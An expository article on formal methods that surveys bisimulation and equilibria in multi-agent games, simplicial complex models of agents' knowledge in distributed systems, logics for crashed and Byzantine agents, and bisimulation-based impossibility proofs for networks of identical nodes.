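Suppose each agent sees every action that every agent has taken. Bisimilar concurrent game structures allow exactly the same sequences of joint actions, so agents have the same strategies in both, and those strategies lead to the same actions. An equilibrium of one is therefore an equilibrium of the other. In the merged game, player 3 can see which player picked b and so knows which one to punish.

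If each agent sees only which basic facts hold at each step, the same proof works, because bisimilar structures also have the same sequences of facts. In the original game, player 3 can then no longer tell s1 from s1′, so the equilibrium disappears.

If strategies depend on states only up to bisimilarity, an agent must choose the same action after two histories whose states are bisimilar at every step. Gutierrez and colleagues justify this by comparing the agent to an outside observer, who sees behaviour but not internal structure. Such a strategy is a kind of uniform strategy, but it still assumes that agents see more than the facts. Two states with the same facts may allow different future behaviour, and an agent can then treat them differently even if nothing it has observed distinguishes them.

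The results for actions and facts also hold for nondeterministic models, in which the same joint action can lead to several states. But some of these models don't allow action-based strategies. Agent Q from the first section has the same structure as one of the paper's examples. A strategy based only on the action "offer" cannot depend on whether "accept" or "reject" is now available, so it cannot safely prescribe either.

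When strategies are based on actions or on facts, all of Strategy Logic is bisimulation-invariant. The invariance therefore holds for every kind of equilibrium that Strategy Logic formulas can define.

### Where conventional strategies are safe

With only two agents, conventional strategies cause no trouble if the goals depend only on facts, as temporal goals do. Two strategies then form an equilibrium exactly when each agent that fails to achieve its goal faces a strategy that blocks that goal whatever the agent does. The blocking agent doesn't have to work out who deviated, since there is only one other agent. Blocking strategies also carry over between bisimilar games. *Synthesising Full-Information Protocols* (2023) proves a similar lemma for its game graphs: if two are bisimilar, one has a winning strategy for a given specification exactly when the other does.

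If goals depend on actions, two agents are enough for a counterexample. In one by Gutierrez and colleagues, an agent starts with action a, b or c, where b and c lead to different but bisimilar states. To reach its goal, the agent needs a different reply from its opponent after b than after c. The opponent can block the goal in both cases only if it can tell the two states apart, so merging them removes the equilibrium. If goals depend on states, replacement preserves equilibria between two agents provided that, roughly, no goal uses a distinction that either of the two models erases.

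Iterated Boolean games are safe for any number of agents. At every step, each agent sets its own yes-or-no variables, and the values chosen become the facts at the next state, so everyone can see who did what. Two histories that are bisimilar at every step must therefore be identical, so conventional strategies already treat bisimilar histories alike. This suggests a practical way to repair other models, by adding facts that record the agents' latest actions. In the three-player example, s1 and s1′ would then have different facts, so no correct tool would merge them.

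### What should give way?

Gutierrez and colleagues consider whether the problem lies in bisimilarity, Nash equilibrium or the definition of a strategy. They think it lies in the definition of a strategy, though they don't claim a definite answer.

Replacing bisimilarity with another standard equivalence does not help. The paper reports that the counterexample also works for alternating bisimulation, although that relation was designed for strategic settings, and for trace equivalence, which is much looser. Since s1 and s1′ lead to identical subgraphs, any comparison based only on what can happen from each state onward will treat them alike.

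An equivalence for Strategy Logic has to take more into account. *Bisimulations for Logics of Strategies* (Belardinelli, Dima and Murano, 2018) defines bisimulations for several fragments of the logic, relating strategies and histories as well as states. It proves that these bisimulations preserve the formulas of their fragments and, in selected cases, that the Hennessy–Milner property holds. If a fragment can express that an equilibrium exists under conventional strategies, its bisimulation must distinguish the two games in the example. An engineer who needs such formulas can use these relations to transfer results, but can merge fewer states.

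Gutierrez and colleagues note that stricter concepts than Nash equilibrium have the same problem. One is subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the strategies to form an equilibrium from every point the game could reach. Showing this takes a different example, since even the original game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium in deterministic strategies. Once play reaches s1, some player always has a reason to change its action.

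Some other solution concepts avoid the problem. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023) proves that bisimilar games agree on whether some outcome in the core satisfies a given LTL formula. An outcome is in the core if no group of agents that fail could deviate together and be sure of achieving all their goals, whatever the other agents did. ATL* can express this condition, so it is bisimulation-invariant. In both versions of the example, the run straight to s4 is in the core because neither player 1 nor player 2 can force its goal alone, and together they cannot achieve both goals. But the core assumes that agents deviate only if success is certain. An agent may also deviate because it expects the others to carry on as before, and Nash equilibrium covers that case.

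The case for changing the definition of a strategy is stronger, because what agents observe is a fact about the system, not a convention. If the real player 3 can see who picked b, the model should represent this through actions or facts. If it cannot, the equilibrium of the original game depends on a threat that player 3 could never carry out, and that the conventional definition wrongly allows.

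### Tools that shrink a model

According to Gutierrez and colleagues, almost every model checker merges identical subgraphs before analysis. This is safe for the mu-calculus and for ATL*, but not for questions about equilibria with three or more agents and conventional strategies. Replacing one component with a bisimilar one can also change which formulas hold in equilibrium, and a strategy computed for the old component may not be valid for the new one.

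If the goals are temporal formulas, merging bisimilar states can destroy equilibria but cannot create them. Given an equilibrium of the smaller model, the agents can use the same strategies in the original by treating merged states alike. Suppose some agent could then gain by treating them differently. Since the other strategies are fixed, its deviation leads to a single run. The agent could have taken the same actions, step by step, in the smaller model and gained there too, so the strategies would not have been an equilibrium. Therefore, if a tool finds an equilibrium in the smaller model, or an equilibrium run that satisfies φ, the result carries over to the original. Answers such as "no equilibrium exists" and "φ holds on every equilibrium run" may not carry over.

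The Equilibrium Verification Environment (EVE) avoids these errors by letting strategies depend on all past actions. It takes a system description and an LTL goal for each agent, and answers all three questions of rational verification. Gutierrez and colleagues described it in 2020 as the only tool for equilibrium analysis whose model of games preserves equilibria under bisimilarity. For each set of agents that might fail to achieve their goals, EVE finds the states from which the others could punish each of them for deviating. It then looks for a run through those states on which the remaining agents achieve theirs.

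EVE assumes that every agent sees every action. If some actions in the real system are private, an equilibrium that EVE reports may rely on punishing an agent whom the others could not identify. A tool that fully accounts for private actions would have to handle imperfect information, under which no algorithm can decide in general whether an equilibrium exists for more than two agents.

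## How do simplicial complexes represent what distributed agents know?

An agent in a distributed system sees only its local state, which consists of its own memory and the messages it has received. A simplicial model is built from these local states. Each point is a local state of one agent, and a world is a set of local states that can occur together. A Kripke model instead starts with whole worlds and specifies which ones each agent cannot tell apart.

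Researchers in distributed computing have used simplicial models since the early 1990s to study what processes can compute when some may fail. In *A simplicial complex model of dynamic epistemic logic for fault-tolerant distributed computing* (2017), Goubault and Rajsbaum connected these models with the logic of knowledge. They argue that a Kripke model looks like a graph but contains a higher-dimensional shape, which the simplicial model makes visible.

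### Vertices, facets and knowledge

A simplicial complex consists of points, called vertices, and finite sets of vertices, called simplices. A simplex with two vertices is an edge, one with three is a triangle, and one with four is a tetrahedron. Every non-empty subset of a simplex is also a simplex of the complex, called a face. A facet is a simplex that is not a face of a larger one.

In a simplicial model, each vertex is a possible local state of one agent. Its colour identifies the agent, and its label gives the basic facts about that agent. Each facet represents a possible global state and has exactly one vertex of every colour, though models in which agents can crash relax this condition. An agent cannot tell two facets apart if they share its vertex, because its local state is the same in both.

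Suppose agents a and b each hold a private bit. There are four vertices, and each of a's vertices can occur with each of b's. The four edges form a cycle:

```
a=0 ------- b=0
 |           |
b=1 ------- a=1
```

On the left edge, a has 0 and b has 1. The vertex a=0 lies on both this edge and the top edge, so a considers exactly these two states possible. Agent a knows its own bit because it is 0 in both states, but does not know b's bit because it differs between them. On the left edge, b also considers the bottom edge possible, and on the top edge, b also considers the right edge possible. In both cases b is unsure of a's bit, so a knows that b does not know it.

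With three agents and one private bit each, the facets are eight triangles, which form the surface of an octahedron. More generally, private bits for n + 1 agents give an n-dimensional sphere. *A Simplicial Complex Model for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Goubault, Ledent and Rajsbaum, 2018) gives an example with a different shape, in which three agents each receive one card from a deck of four and the last card stays hidden. The model has 12 vertices, one for each agent and card, and 24 triangles, one for each deal. The triangles form a torus, the surface of a ring. Six triangles meet at each vertex because an agent who sees only its own card considers six deals possible.

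### The correspondence with Kripke models

A Kripke model corresponds to a simplicial model with one facet for each world and, for each agent, one vertex for each class of worlds that the agent cannot tell apart. Two facets share an agent's vertex exactly when the agent cannot tell their worlds apart. In the other direction, the facets become the worlds, and an agent cannot tell two worlds apart when their facets share its vertex.

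K_aφ is true at a facet when φ is true at every facet that contains the same a-vertex. Goubault and colleagues proved that translating a model to the other setting and back gives a copy of the original, and that every formula keeps its truth value. The correspondence also covers structure-preserving maps between models, so mathematicians can move arguments about these maps between the two settings.

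The result applies to Kripke models that meet two conditions:

- **Proper:** at least one agent can tell any two different worlds apart.
- **Local:** every basic fact concerns one agent, and that agent always knows whether it is true.

The second condition corresponds to the axiom K_a p ∨ K_a ¬p, where p is a basic fact about agent a, such as "a's bit is 0". Adding this axiom to S5 gives a complete system, so every formula true in all simplicial models has a proof. The first condition needs no axiom, because formulas about what individual agents know cannot express it.

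The locality axiom excludes facts that no agent can observe, such as "the two bits are equal" in the example above. A modeller can sometimes express such a fact through local ones. *Knowledge and simplicial complexes* (van Ditmarsch, Goubault and colleagues, 2020) describes a model with three worlds in a row. The fact p is true in the first and third worlds but not in the second. Agent a cannot distinguish the first two worlds and agent b cannot distinguish the last two, so neither agent always knows whether p is true.

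We can make the model local by giving each agent a fact of its own, with q_a true in the first two worlds and q_b true only in the first. Each agent always knows whether its own fact is true, and p is true exactly when q_a and q_b are both true or both false. The new model therefore carries the same information, and its simplicial complex is a path of three edges. Such a replacement can fail for infinite models. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give an endless row of worlds in which p alternates between true and false, and no formula built from the local facts their method supplies is true in exactly the worlds where p is true.

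### Shared faces and connected pieces

A group has distributed knowledge of φ at a facet if φ is true at every facet that shares the face formed by the group members' vertices. In the card deal, suppose one agent holds card 0, another holds card 1, and they show each other their cards. Their two vertices form an edge that lies on two triangles, one where the third agent holds card 2 and one where it holds card 3. Each agent alone considered six deals possible, and now only two remain. The vertices of all three agents lie together only on the actual triangle, so the three agents have distributed knowledge of everything that is true there.

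A fact is common knowledge among all agents at a facet if it is true at every facet reachable by a chain in which neighbouring facets share a vertex. These facets form one connected component of the complex. On the cycle of private bits, such chains reach all four edges, so neither bit is common knowledge. For common knowledge within a smaller group of agents, neighbouring facets in the chain must share a vertex belonging to a member of that group.

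van Ditmarsch and colleagues also define a notion between the two, in which neighbouring facets must share a larger face. If they must share at least an edge, the result is common knowledge among pairs: every pair knows the fact after pooling its information, every pair knows that every pair knows it, and so on. In one of their examples, two strips of triangles meet only at a vertex of agent b. Agent c's bit is 1 throughout one strip and 0 throughout the other. Its value is not common knowledge, because b's vertex connects the strips. It is common knowledge among pairs, however, because no chain of shared edges leads from one strip to the other.

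### Worlds with the same vertices

Suppose there are two worlds that neither agent a nor agent b can tell apart. Each agent then has only one local state, so the model has only two vertices. A simplicial complex has at most one edge between two vertices, so the two worlds would collapse into one.

In *Semi-simplicial Set Models for Distributed Knowledge*, Goubault, Kniazev and colleagues (2023) use semi-simplicial sets. Unlike simplicial complexes, these allow several edges to join the same two vertices, and two triangles to have the same corners without having the same sides. Two parallel edges represent two worlds that neither agent can tell apart alone but that the pair can tell apart together. If even the pair cannot tell the worlds apart, the model assigns both to a single edge.

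In one example, three sensors have overlapping fields of view. Each sensor can only count targets, and each sees exactly one. There are five possible worlds. All three sensors may see the same target, all may see different ones, or two may see the same target while the third sees another, which can happen in three ways. A single sensor cannot rule out any of these worlds, so it has one vertex. Two sensors can compare what they see and determine whether it is the same target, so each pair of vertices has two edges, one for "same target" and one for "different targets". Each world is a triangle on the same three vertices, and no two triangles have the same three edges.

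The sensors' ability to compare targets is additional information that the model assigns to groups, and it would not follow from pooling their individual counts. Every model of this kind is still bisimilar to one based on an ordinary simplicial complex, even when bisimulation also has to match the steps of groups. The construction unravels the model by making a separate copy of each world for every route that leads to it. The two models therefore satisfy the same formulas about individual and distributed knowledge. But unravelling turns the five worlds of the sensor model into infinitely many, arranged like a tree instead of in the original shape, so the semi-simplicial set is far more practical for model checking.

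### Bisimilar complexes with different shapes

A bisimulation between two simplicial models links facets instead of worlds. The three conditions (same facts, forth and back) are as before, except that a step for agent a now leads to any facet that shares a's vertex. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues prove that the Hennessy–Milner theorem carries over to finite complexes. They also show why the relation has to link whole facets. Suppose one complex has a middle triangle on which three agents all have bit 1, with another triangle attached to each of its sides. A second complex lacks the middle triangle but keeps its three sides. The two complexes have the same vertices and edges, so comparing only those would reveal no difference, even though only the first complex contains a state in which all three bits are 1.

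Larger differences in shape can be harder to detect. Go round the cycle of private bits twice, using new vertices for the second round:

```
a=0 -- b=0 -- a=1 -- b=1 -- a=0 -- b=0 -- a=1 -- b=1 -- (back to start)
```

We can link each of the eight edges to the edge of the original cycle with the same bits. At each end of an edge, the neighbouring edge has the same bits as the corresponding neighbour on the shorter cycle, so all three conditions hold. Therefore, no modal formula can express the length of the cycle. Topologists call the longer cycle a covering of the shorter one, and van Ditmarsch and colleagues prove that a covering that preserves the basic facts is always bisimilar to the complex it covers.

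We can also unroll the cycle into an infinite path that repeats the same four vertices in both directions. The path is still bisimilar to the cycle, although it has no hole. Modal formulas thus cannot express that a complex has a hole, or how many it has. They can describe how facets with particular facts are arranged around the current facet, but they cannot describe pieces that are not connected to it.

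The basic facts limit how much bisimilar complexes can differ in shape. With private bits, every vertex of a bisimilar complex must have at least two neighbours, one for each value of the other agent's bit, so a finite complex always contains a cycle. If all of a's vertices carry the same facts, and so do all of b's, this constraint disappears and the cycle is bisimilar to a single edge. A tool that merges bisimilar facets would then remove the hole. Topological arguments about a system should therefore use the original complex, before any merging.

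### Messages as products of complexes

Action models also have a simplicial form. Each vertex is an action as one agent experiences it, and each facet is an event made up of one such action for every agent. Suppose a sends its bit to b, but the message may get lost:

```
b hears 0 -- a sends 0 -- b hears nothing -- a sends 1 -- b hears 1
```

The vertex "a sends 0" has the precondition that a's bit is 0, and "a sends 1" has the precondition that it is 1. Agent b's vertices have no preconditions. To update the cycle of private bits, we combine each edge of the cycle with each event whose preconditions hold on that edge. Each vertex of the new edge pairs an agent's old local state with its action.

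Each old edge gives two new ones, because the message either arrives or gets lost. The four edges where b receives nothing form the original cycle. The other four are attached to it, two at each of a's vertices, and b knows a's bit on all of them. But a's vertex is the same whether or not the message arrived, so a does not know that b knows. The complex is still connected, so a's bit is not common knowledge.

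If we delete "b hears nothing", so that the message is certain to arrive, only the four hanging edges remain. They form two separate paths, one where a's bit is 0 and one where it is 1. Reliable communication has disconnected the complex and made a's bit common knowledge.

Suppose both agents send their bits and at most one message gets lost. Each edge of the original cycle becomes a path of three edges, for "only b hears", "both hear" and "only a hears", which makes a cycle of twelve edges. Dividing simplices into smaller ones like this is called subdivision. It usually changes what the agents know. Here, both agents know both bits on the middle edge of each path. But the complex stays connected and keeps its hole. Goubault and Rajsbaum show that a class of unreliable exchanges preserves the topology of the initial complex in this sense, even over many rounds.

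A public announcement deletes the facets where it is false. In the simplicial model of the muddy children puzzle with three children, each of the eight worlds is a triangle, and each of the twelve vertices is a child's local state. Each vertex lies on two triangles because a child is unsure only about her own forehead. The father's announcement that at least one child is muddy removes the triangle where all three are clean. Each vertex of that triangle now lies on only one remaining triangle, so a child in that local state knows that she is muddy.

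Goubault and colleagues attached preconditions to whole facets in 2018, while van Ditmarsch and colleagues attach them to vertices. Using vertices suits distributed systems, where each agent decides what to do from its own local state. It can also make the description much shorter. In one of their examples, agents try to agree on a bit, and each has four possible actions that the others cannot observe. For n agents, the simplicial action model has 4n vertices, while a conventional action model needs 4ⁿ events. With ten agents, that is 40 vertices compared with more than a million events. A vertex can also change the agent's own facts, for example by resetting its bit to 1.

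### An operator for secrets

Vertices can carry information besides basic facts. *A Logic of Secrecy on Simplicial Models* (Wang, April 2026) uses them to record which facts an agent is keeping secret. In earlier logics, any fact that only one agent knew was that agent's secret, even if it was trivial.

Wang adds a list of designated secrets to each vertex, where each secret is a set of facets. The formula S_aφ, "φ is a's secret", is true at a facet if a knows φ there and the set of facets where φ is true is on the list at a's vertex. A set may be on the list only if, at every facet that contains the vertex, each other agent considers some facet outside the set possible. So when S_aφ is true, a knows that no other agent knows whether φ is true.

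On the cycle of private bits, the list at the vertex a=0 can include "a's bit is 0", because b always considers a=1 possible. But a fact that follows from a secret need not be secret itself. "At least one of the bits is 0" follows from "a's bit is 0", but it cannot be on the list because b knows it whenever b's own bit is 0.

A conjunction of secrets is also not automatically a secret. In one of Wang's examples, a and b each hold a number from 0 to 2, and a's number is 0. "a's number is not 1" and "a's number is not 2" are both designated secrets, but their conjunction, "a's number is 0", is not. The logic permits this because the modeller chooses which statements are secrets. An engineer who wants the number itself to count as a secret has to designate it separately.

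Wang presents a set of axioms and proves it complete for two or more agents. Besides the S5 principles, it includes three about secrets: an agent knows its secrets, no other agent knows them, and an agent knows which facts are its secrets. Locality is not among the axioms, because Wang attaches basic facts to facets rather than vertices. Because no other agent knows an agent's secrets, a password known to two agents is not a secret of either, so a shared secret needs a different operator. An engineer using this logic to verify a system mainly needs to check that the designated sets meet the condition on the other agents' uncertainty. If a message lets b rule out every facet outside a set, that set can no longer be on a's list of designated sets.

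## What changes when some agents may have crashed?

In the complexes described so far, every facet contains a vertex for every agent. A crashed agent has no local state, so the facets where it has crashed contain no vertex for it. A complex with such facets is called impure. Logicians call an agent dead in the facets that lack its vertex and alive in the others.

### A missing message

*Simplicial Models for the Epistemic Logic of Faulty Agents* (Goubault, Kniazev and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which agents a, b and c work in synchronous rounds. In each round, every agent sends a message to both of the others, and at most one agent crashes. A message always arrives by the end of the round unless its sender crashed before sending it, so an agent that doesn't receive a message knows that the sender has crashed. In an asynchronous system, a missing message wouldn't show that its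 sender had crashed, because the message might only be late. Pure complexes are enough to model asynchronous systems.

After one round, the complex has ten facets. One is a triangle, where nobody has crashed. The other nine are edges, three for each agent that may have crashed. If c crashed, its messages may have reached only a, only b, or neither:

```
a heard b, c --1-- b heard a --2-- a heard b --3-- b heard a, c
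```

On edge 1, c's message reached only a, on edge 2 it reached neither agent, and on edge 3 it reached only b. On edge 1, b knows that c is dead, but a does not, because a's vertex there is also a corner of the triangle. The other end of the path is also a corner, so the path and one side of the triangle enclose a hole. The complex has three such holes, one for each agent that may crash.

A crash can also erase information. Suppose a starts with a bit that b and c do not know, so the system has two possible initial states. If a crashes before sending anything, b and c end up in the same local states whatever the bit was, so both initial states lead to the same edge. Because they share this edge, there are 19 facets after one round, rather than the 20 there would be if they shared none.

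The model leaves out crashes that happen after both of the crashing agent's messages have arrived. If c crashes then, a and b are in the same local states as if c were alive, so the situation corresponds to a side of the triangle, which is a face but not a facet. To include such crashes, we have to count the triangle's three sides as worlds too, for a total of 13 worlds.

The omission can lead to a wrong answer. Suppose a and b share what they know and find that both have heard from c. In the ten-world model, their two vertices lie together only on the triangle, so they have distributed knowledge that c is alive. But if c can crash just after sending its last message, they don't have that knowledge in the actual system.

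### What does a dead agent know?

If we apply the usual two-valued definition of K_c in a world where c is dead, no world shares c's vertex, so K_cφ is vacuously true for every φ. The dead agent therefore "knows" everything, including contradictions.

The resulting logic is based on KB4. It keeps the S5 principles that agents know what they know and what they do not know, but drops the principle that whatever an agent knows is true. Goubault and colleagues show that this principle still holds for live agents, and that live agents know they are alive. In the corresponding Kripke models, each agent's relation is an equivalence relation on the worlds where the agent is alive and relates no other worlds. The formula K_c⊥ means "c is dead", since only a dead agent can know a contradiction.

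Under the three-valued reading, formulas about dead agents are undefined, meaning neither true nor false:

- A basic fact about agent a is defined where a is alive.
- "Not φ" is defined where φ is, and "φ and ψ" is defined where both parts are.
- K_aφ is defined where a is alive and considers possible at least one facet where φ is defined. It is then true if φ is true at all such facets.

Suppose agent a cannot distinguish an edge, where c is dead and b's bit is 0, from a triangle, where the bits of b and c are both 1. Then a knows that c's bit is 1, because of these two facets, only the triangle defines c's bit, and it is 1 there. Bílková, van Ditmarsch and colleagues (2024), in *Bisimulation for Impure Simplicial Complexes*, call such knowledge defeasible, since a may later learn that c is dead.

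In the same example, a also knows that if c's bit is 1, then b's bit is 1, because this implication too is defined only at the triangle. But a does not know that b's bit is 1, because b's bit is 0 on the edge. The three-valued reading therefore violates a different S5 principle, that an agent who knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ also knows ψ. *Impure Simplicial Complexes* (2022) gives a complete set of axioms for this logic, a variation on S5 that changes this principle. *On Two- and Three-valued Semantics for Impure Simplicial Complexes* (2023) translates formulas into the two-valued logic in a way that expresses their three-valued meaning.

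Yang (2025), in *Impure Simplicial Complex and Term-Modal Logic with Assignment Operators*, finds neither reading satisfactory. It sounds absurd that a dead agent knows a contradiction, and the rules for when a formula is defined are complicated. Yang discusses the formula "a knows that b knows that c's bit is 1" in a situation where a considers it possible that b is dead. Both readings make it true. But it could mean either of two things about b:

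- a knows that *if* b is alive, b knows c's bit.
- a knows that b *is* alive and knows c's bit.

Only the first is true here, but an engineer who needs b to act on the information needs the second to be true. The same ambiguity arises for c, which gives four versions. Yang's language avoids the ambiguity because every reference to an agent's facts or knowledge must follow either "if this agent is alive" or "this agent is alive and".

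### The edge and the triangle

Bílková and colleagues show that the three-valued reading causes trouble for bisimulation. They compare two models:

```
Larger model:   edge X        a=1, b=0         c is dead
                triangle Y    a=1, b=0, c=1    c is alive
                (X and Y share a's vertex but not b's)

Smaller model:  triangle Y′   a=1, b=0, c=1    c is alive
```

At Y, agent a is unsure whether c is alive, while at Y′, a knows that c is alive. However, Y and Y′ satisfy exactly the same formulas if the language has only basic facts about the agents' bits, "and", "not" and the knowledge operators.

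The reason is that X never contradicts Y. Every formula that is defined at X has the same value at Y, which we can check by working up from short formulas to long ones:

- The bits of a and b are the same at both facets.
- A formula K_aψ has the same value at both because they share a's vertex.
- For K_bψ, b considers only the actual facet possible in each case. The value is therefore that of the shorter formula ψ, on which X and Y already agree.
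- No formula K_cψ is defined at X.

To evaluate K_aψ at Y, we look at ψ at both X and Y. If ψ is undefined at X, we ignore X, and if it is defined there, it has the same value as at Y. Either way, the result for K_aψ at Y is the same as at Y′, where there is no X to consider.

If the Hennessy–Milner property held for this language, a bisimulation would therefore have to link Y to Y′. Agent a has a step from Y to X, so the "forth" condition requires a matching step from Y′ to a facet linked to X. The only step from Y′ leads back to Y′, which cannot be linked to X because "c's bit is 1" is true at Y′ and undefined at X.

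Bílková and colleagues prove that no rule based on a fixed number of steps can identify facets like X, which add nothing, so such a rule cannot save the property by letting bisimulation ignore them. For any such rule, they construct models in which an extra facet leads to a chain of further facets longer than the distance the rule inspects. Whether the extra facet affects any formula depends on which agents are alive at the far end of the chain.

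The difference between Y and Y′ matters in practice. Suppose a should start a backup for c whenever it is not sure that c is running. Then a should start one at Y but not at Y′, yet every specification in this language gives the same result for both, because the language cannot express failure. Under the two-valued reading, K_c⊥ means that c is dead, so "a considers K_c⊥ possible" is true at Y and false at Y′.

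### Adding "alive" to the language

Adding a basic fact alive(c) for each agent c, defined at every facet, repairs the three-valued reading. K_a alive(c) is then false at Y and true at Y′. A bisimulation for this language links two facets only if the same agents are alive in both and those agents have the same basic facts. The "forth" and "back" conditions do not change. For finite models, partition refinement still works if it starts by separating facets with different live agents or different facts.

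Bílková and colleagues also define this relation for Kripke models and call it life bisimulation. A world in such a model may still have a value for a dead agent's bit. Life bisimulation ignores these values, which ordinary bisimulation would compare.

Bisimilar facets satisfy the same formulas, by the usual induction. The converse is harder to prove because a formula can be undefined as well as true or false. The standard proof uses formulas that are true at one facet and not true at certain others. If a formula has these values the wrong way round, the proof uses its negation instead. This does not work if the formula is undefined at the facet where it should be true, because its negation is undefined there too.

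To solve this problem, Bílková and colleagues use life trees, which record which agents must be alive, and where, for a formula to be defined. For "c knows that d knows that a's bit is 1", the life tree is a single branch:

```
{c} --c--> {c, d} --d--> {a, d}
```

The formula is defined at a facet if the tree fits into the model starting from that facet. This means that agent c is alive there, c considers possible a facet where d is alive, and at that facet d considers possible a facet where a is alive.

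In a simplified version of one of their examples, agents a, b and c are alive at the current facet. Agent c also considers possible a facet with only c and d, and another with only c and e. The tree fits as far as the facet with c and d, but there a is dead and d considers no other facet possible, so the formula is undefined at the current facet.

The proof needs a new formula that is true at the current facet and false at every facet where the original formula is defined. The point where the tree stops fitting determines this formula, which is the negation of "c considers it possible that d considers it possible that a is alive."

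The new formula depends on the facet, and no general translation exists. One example is "a's bit is 1, and b knows that c's bit is 1". A formula that is true exactly where this one is undefined would have to be true where a is dead and where only a is alive. It could not contain any knowledge operator, because K_a is undefined where a is dead and every other agent's operator is undefined where only a is alive. But without knowledge operators, it could not express whether b considers it possible that c is alive.

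With life trees, the rest of the standard proof works. It shows that two facets are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same formulas, including those with "alive", provided that each agent considers only finitely many facets possible at each facet.

### Which crashes should a model allow?

For the two-valued reading, Goubault and colleagues match properties of a model with axioms of its logic. "Survivors" are the agents alive at the current world.

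| Property of the model | Corresponding axiom, in words |
|---|---|
| Every agent is alive in every world | Every agent is alive (so whatever an agent knows is true) |
| Only facets are worlds | The survivors have distributed knowledge of who is dead |
| Every face is also a world | Any group of live agents considers it possible that all others are dead |
| No world is without agents | At least one agent is alive |
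| The survivors together can tell apart any two worlds where exactly they are alive | If φ is true, the survivors have distributed knowledge that φ is true unless another agent is alive |

The first property restores S5. Allowing semi-simplicial sets instead of ordinary complexes does not change the axioms.

An engineer's main decision is which faces to count as worlds. If only facets count, every crash is detectable, meaning the survivors can identify the dead agents by pooling their information. If every face counts, any number of agents may crash unnoticed as long as one survives. The broadcast model with 13 worlds lies between these extremes, as does a shared-memory system in which agents can crash only before the start. Neither the axiom for detectable crashes nor the one for undetectable crashes holds in these intermediate models, so a proof that uses either may reach false conclusions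 about the real system.

Cynthia Dwork and Yoram Moses had earlier handled crashes differently, keeping a crashed agent in every world and giving it the local state "fail". This preserves S5 but requires additional knowledge operators that take account of which agents have failed.

### Agents that misbehave

Byzantine agents may do anything, including telling different lies to different agents. A message φ from such an agent does not show that φ is true. *A Logic for Repair and State Recovery in Byzantine Fault-tolerant Multi-agent Systems* (2024) notes that knowledge is therefore often unachievable, and uses a weaker notion called hope.

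The formula H_iφ, "agent i hopes that φ", is true at every world where i is faulty. Where i is correct, it requires φ to be true at every world i's relation leads to. *Communication Modalities* (2024) uses hope to express the information a message carries. If i sends φ, the receiver learns only that either φ is true or i is faulty. But if at most one agent is faulty and two agents send φ, the receiver can conclude that φ is true, since at least one of them is correct.

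Hope has the logic KB4, as does the knowledge of agents that may be dead. *Self-Correcting Gossip Protocols* (2026) explains that an agent's relation for hope is empty in the part of the model where that agent is faulty, so a faulty agent "hopes" everything. This rule suits messages because a receiver learns nothing from a faulty agent's message, although the equivalent rule for knowledge, that dead agents know everything, seemed absurd. Earlier logics of hope assumed that a faulty agent stays faulty, but the logic for repair also covers systems that detect faulty agents, correct them and let them rejoin.

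When agents may fail, small differences in wording can change what a specification requires. In Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, agents must decide on a common value at the same time. van der Meyden (2025), in *Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange*, notes that some of the literature states requirements for agents that are "nonfaulty" and some for agents that have "not yet failed". An agent that decides now and crashes in the next round has not yet failed when it decides, but it is not nonfaulty if that means never failing during the run.

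Van der Meyden also studies protocols in which agents exchange less than everything they know. Under certain conditions, a program whose decisions depend on formulas about agents' knowledge yields a protocol that is optimal among those that exchange the same information. *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (2025) applies the epistemic model checker MCK to variants of Byzantine Agreement, and says there has been comparatively little work of this kind.

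Work on simplicial models has mostly dealt with crashes. In *Unbelievably Complex*, van Ditmarsch, Gomes and colleagues (2026) argue that arbitrary faults require a notion of belief, because an agent may be alive and wrong. They give each vertex a "direction", which specifies which of the faces containing that vertex the agent considers possible. The actual facet need not be among them. Suppose two triangles share the vertices of agents a and c, and b's bit is 1 in one triangle and 0 in the other. If a considers only the triangle where the bit is 0 possible, then in the other triangle a falsely believes that b's bit is 0.

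An agent can also disregard another. If Alice has received inconsistent information from Bob, her vertex may lead only to faces without him. Her beliefs about Bob are then undefined, but she can still have correct beliefs about everyone else. The language has no atoms for "alive", and van Ditmarsch and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot express one agent's uncertainty about whether another is alive.

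## How do these models show that agents cannot complete a task?

Bisimilar states satisfy the same formulas. In some networks, bisimilar agents therefore can never produce different outputs, however long they communicate, so a task that requires different outputs from them is impossible.

### Networks of identical agents

*Weak Models of Distributed Computing, with Connections to Modal Logic* (Hella, Järvisalo and colleagues, 2012) studies networks in which every node runs the same deterministic program and has no name. At the start, the only information a node has is its degree (its number of neighbours). In each round it sends messages to its neighbours, receives theirs and updates its state.

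The network is treated as a Kripke model in which the worlds are the nodes, the relations are the communication links, and the basic facts are the nodes' degrees. A node can check ◇φ in one round if every neighbour reports whether φ is true there, so a formula with n nested diamonds takes n rounds to evaluate. Conversely, if a program stops within a fixed number of rounds, some formula is true at exactly the nodes where the program outputs 1. Bisimilar nodes satisfy the same formulas, so they must give the same output, and no program can complete a task that requires their outputs to differ. This also holds for programs without a fixed time limit, because on any particular network such a program stops after some number of rounds, and a version that counts rounds and stops at that number gives the same outputs.

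Suppose a hub has three neighbours, called leaves, each connected only to the hub. The task is for exactly one leaf to output 1. If the hub has to send the same message to every leaf, the relation that links every leaf to every leaf and the hub to itself is a bisimulation, because the leaves all have degree 1 and the same neighbour. All leaves then give the same output, so the task is impossible. If the hub can send a different message through each of its numbered ports, one round is enough. The hub sends each port's number through that port, and only the leaf that receives 1 outputs 1.

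Hella and colleagues compare seven models, which differ in how nodes send and receive messages, and prove that they have only four levels of power. Each level can solve every task that the weaker ones can, and at least one more:

| What nodes can do | Task that is impossible one level down |
|---|---|
| Send one message to all neighbours, and see which messages arrive but not how many copies | |
| Also count the copies | Mark each node that has an odd number of neighbours with odd degree |
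| Also send different messages through numbered ports | Choose one leaf of a star |
| Also use the same number for sending to and receiving from a neighbour | Avoid giving the same output everywhere on certain symmetric networks |

Each of these impossibility proofs uses bisimulation. For example, a node that cannot count copies of a message sees the same set of messages, "odd" and "even", whether one or two of its three neighbours have odd degree. If nodes can count, the bisimulation must also match the number of links.

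The models collapse to four levels partly because nodes with numbered ports don't need to count identical messages. If d is the largest degree in the network, nodes can exchange their histories for 2d rounds, after which no node receives identical messages from two neighbours. Hella and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks they use to separate the levels are contrived, and they leave open whether the levels also differ on yes-or-no questions about the network.

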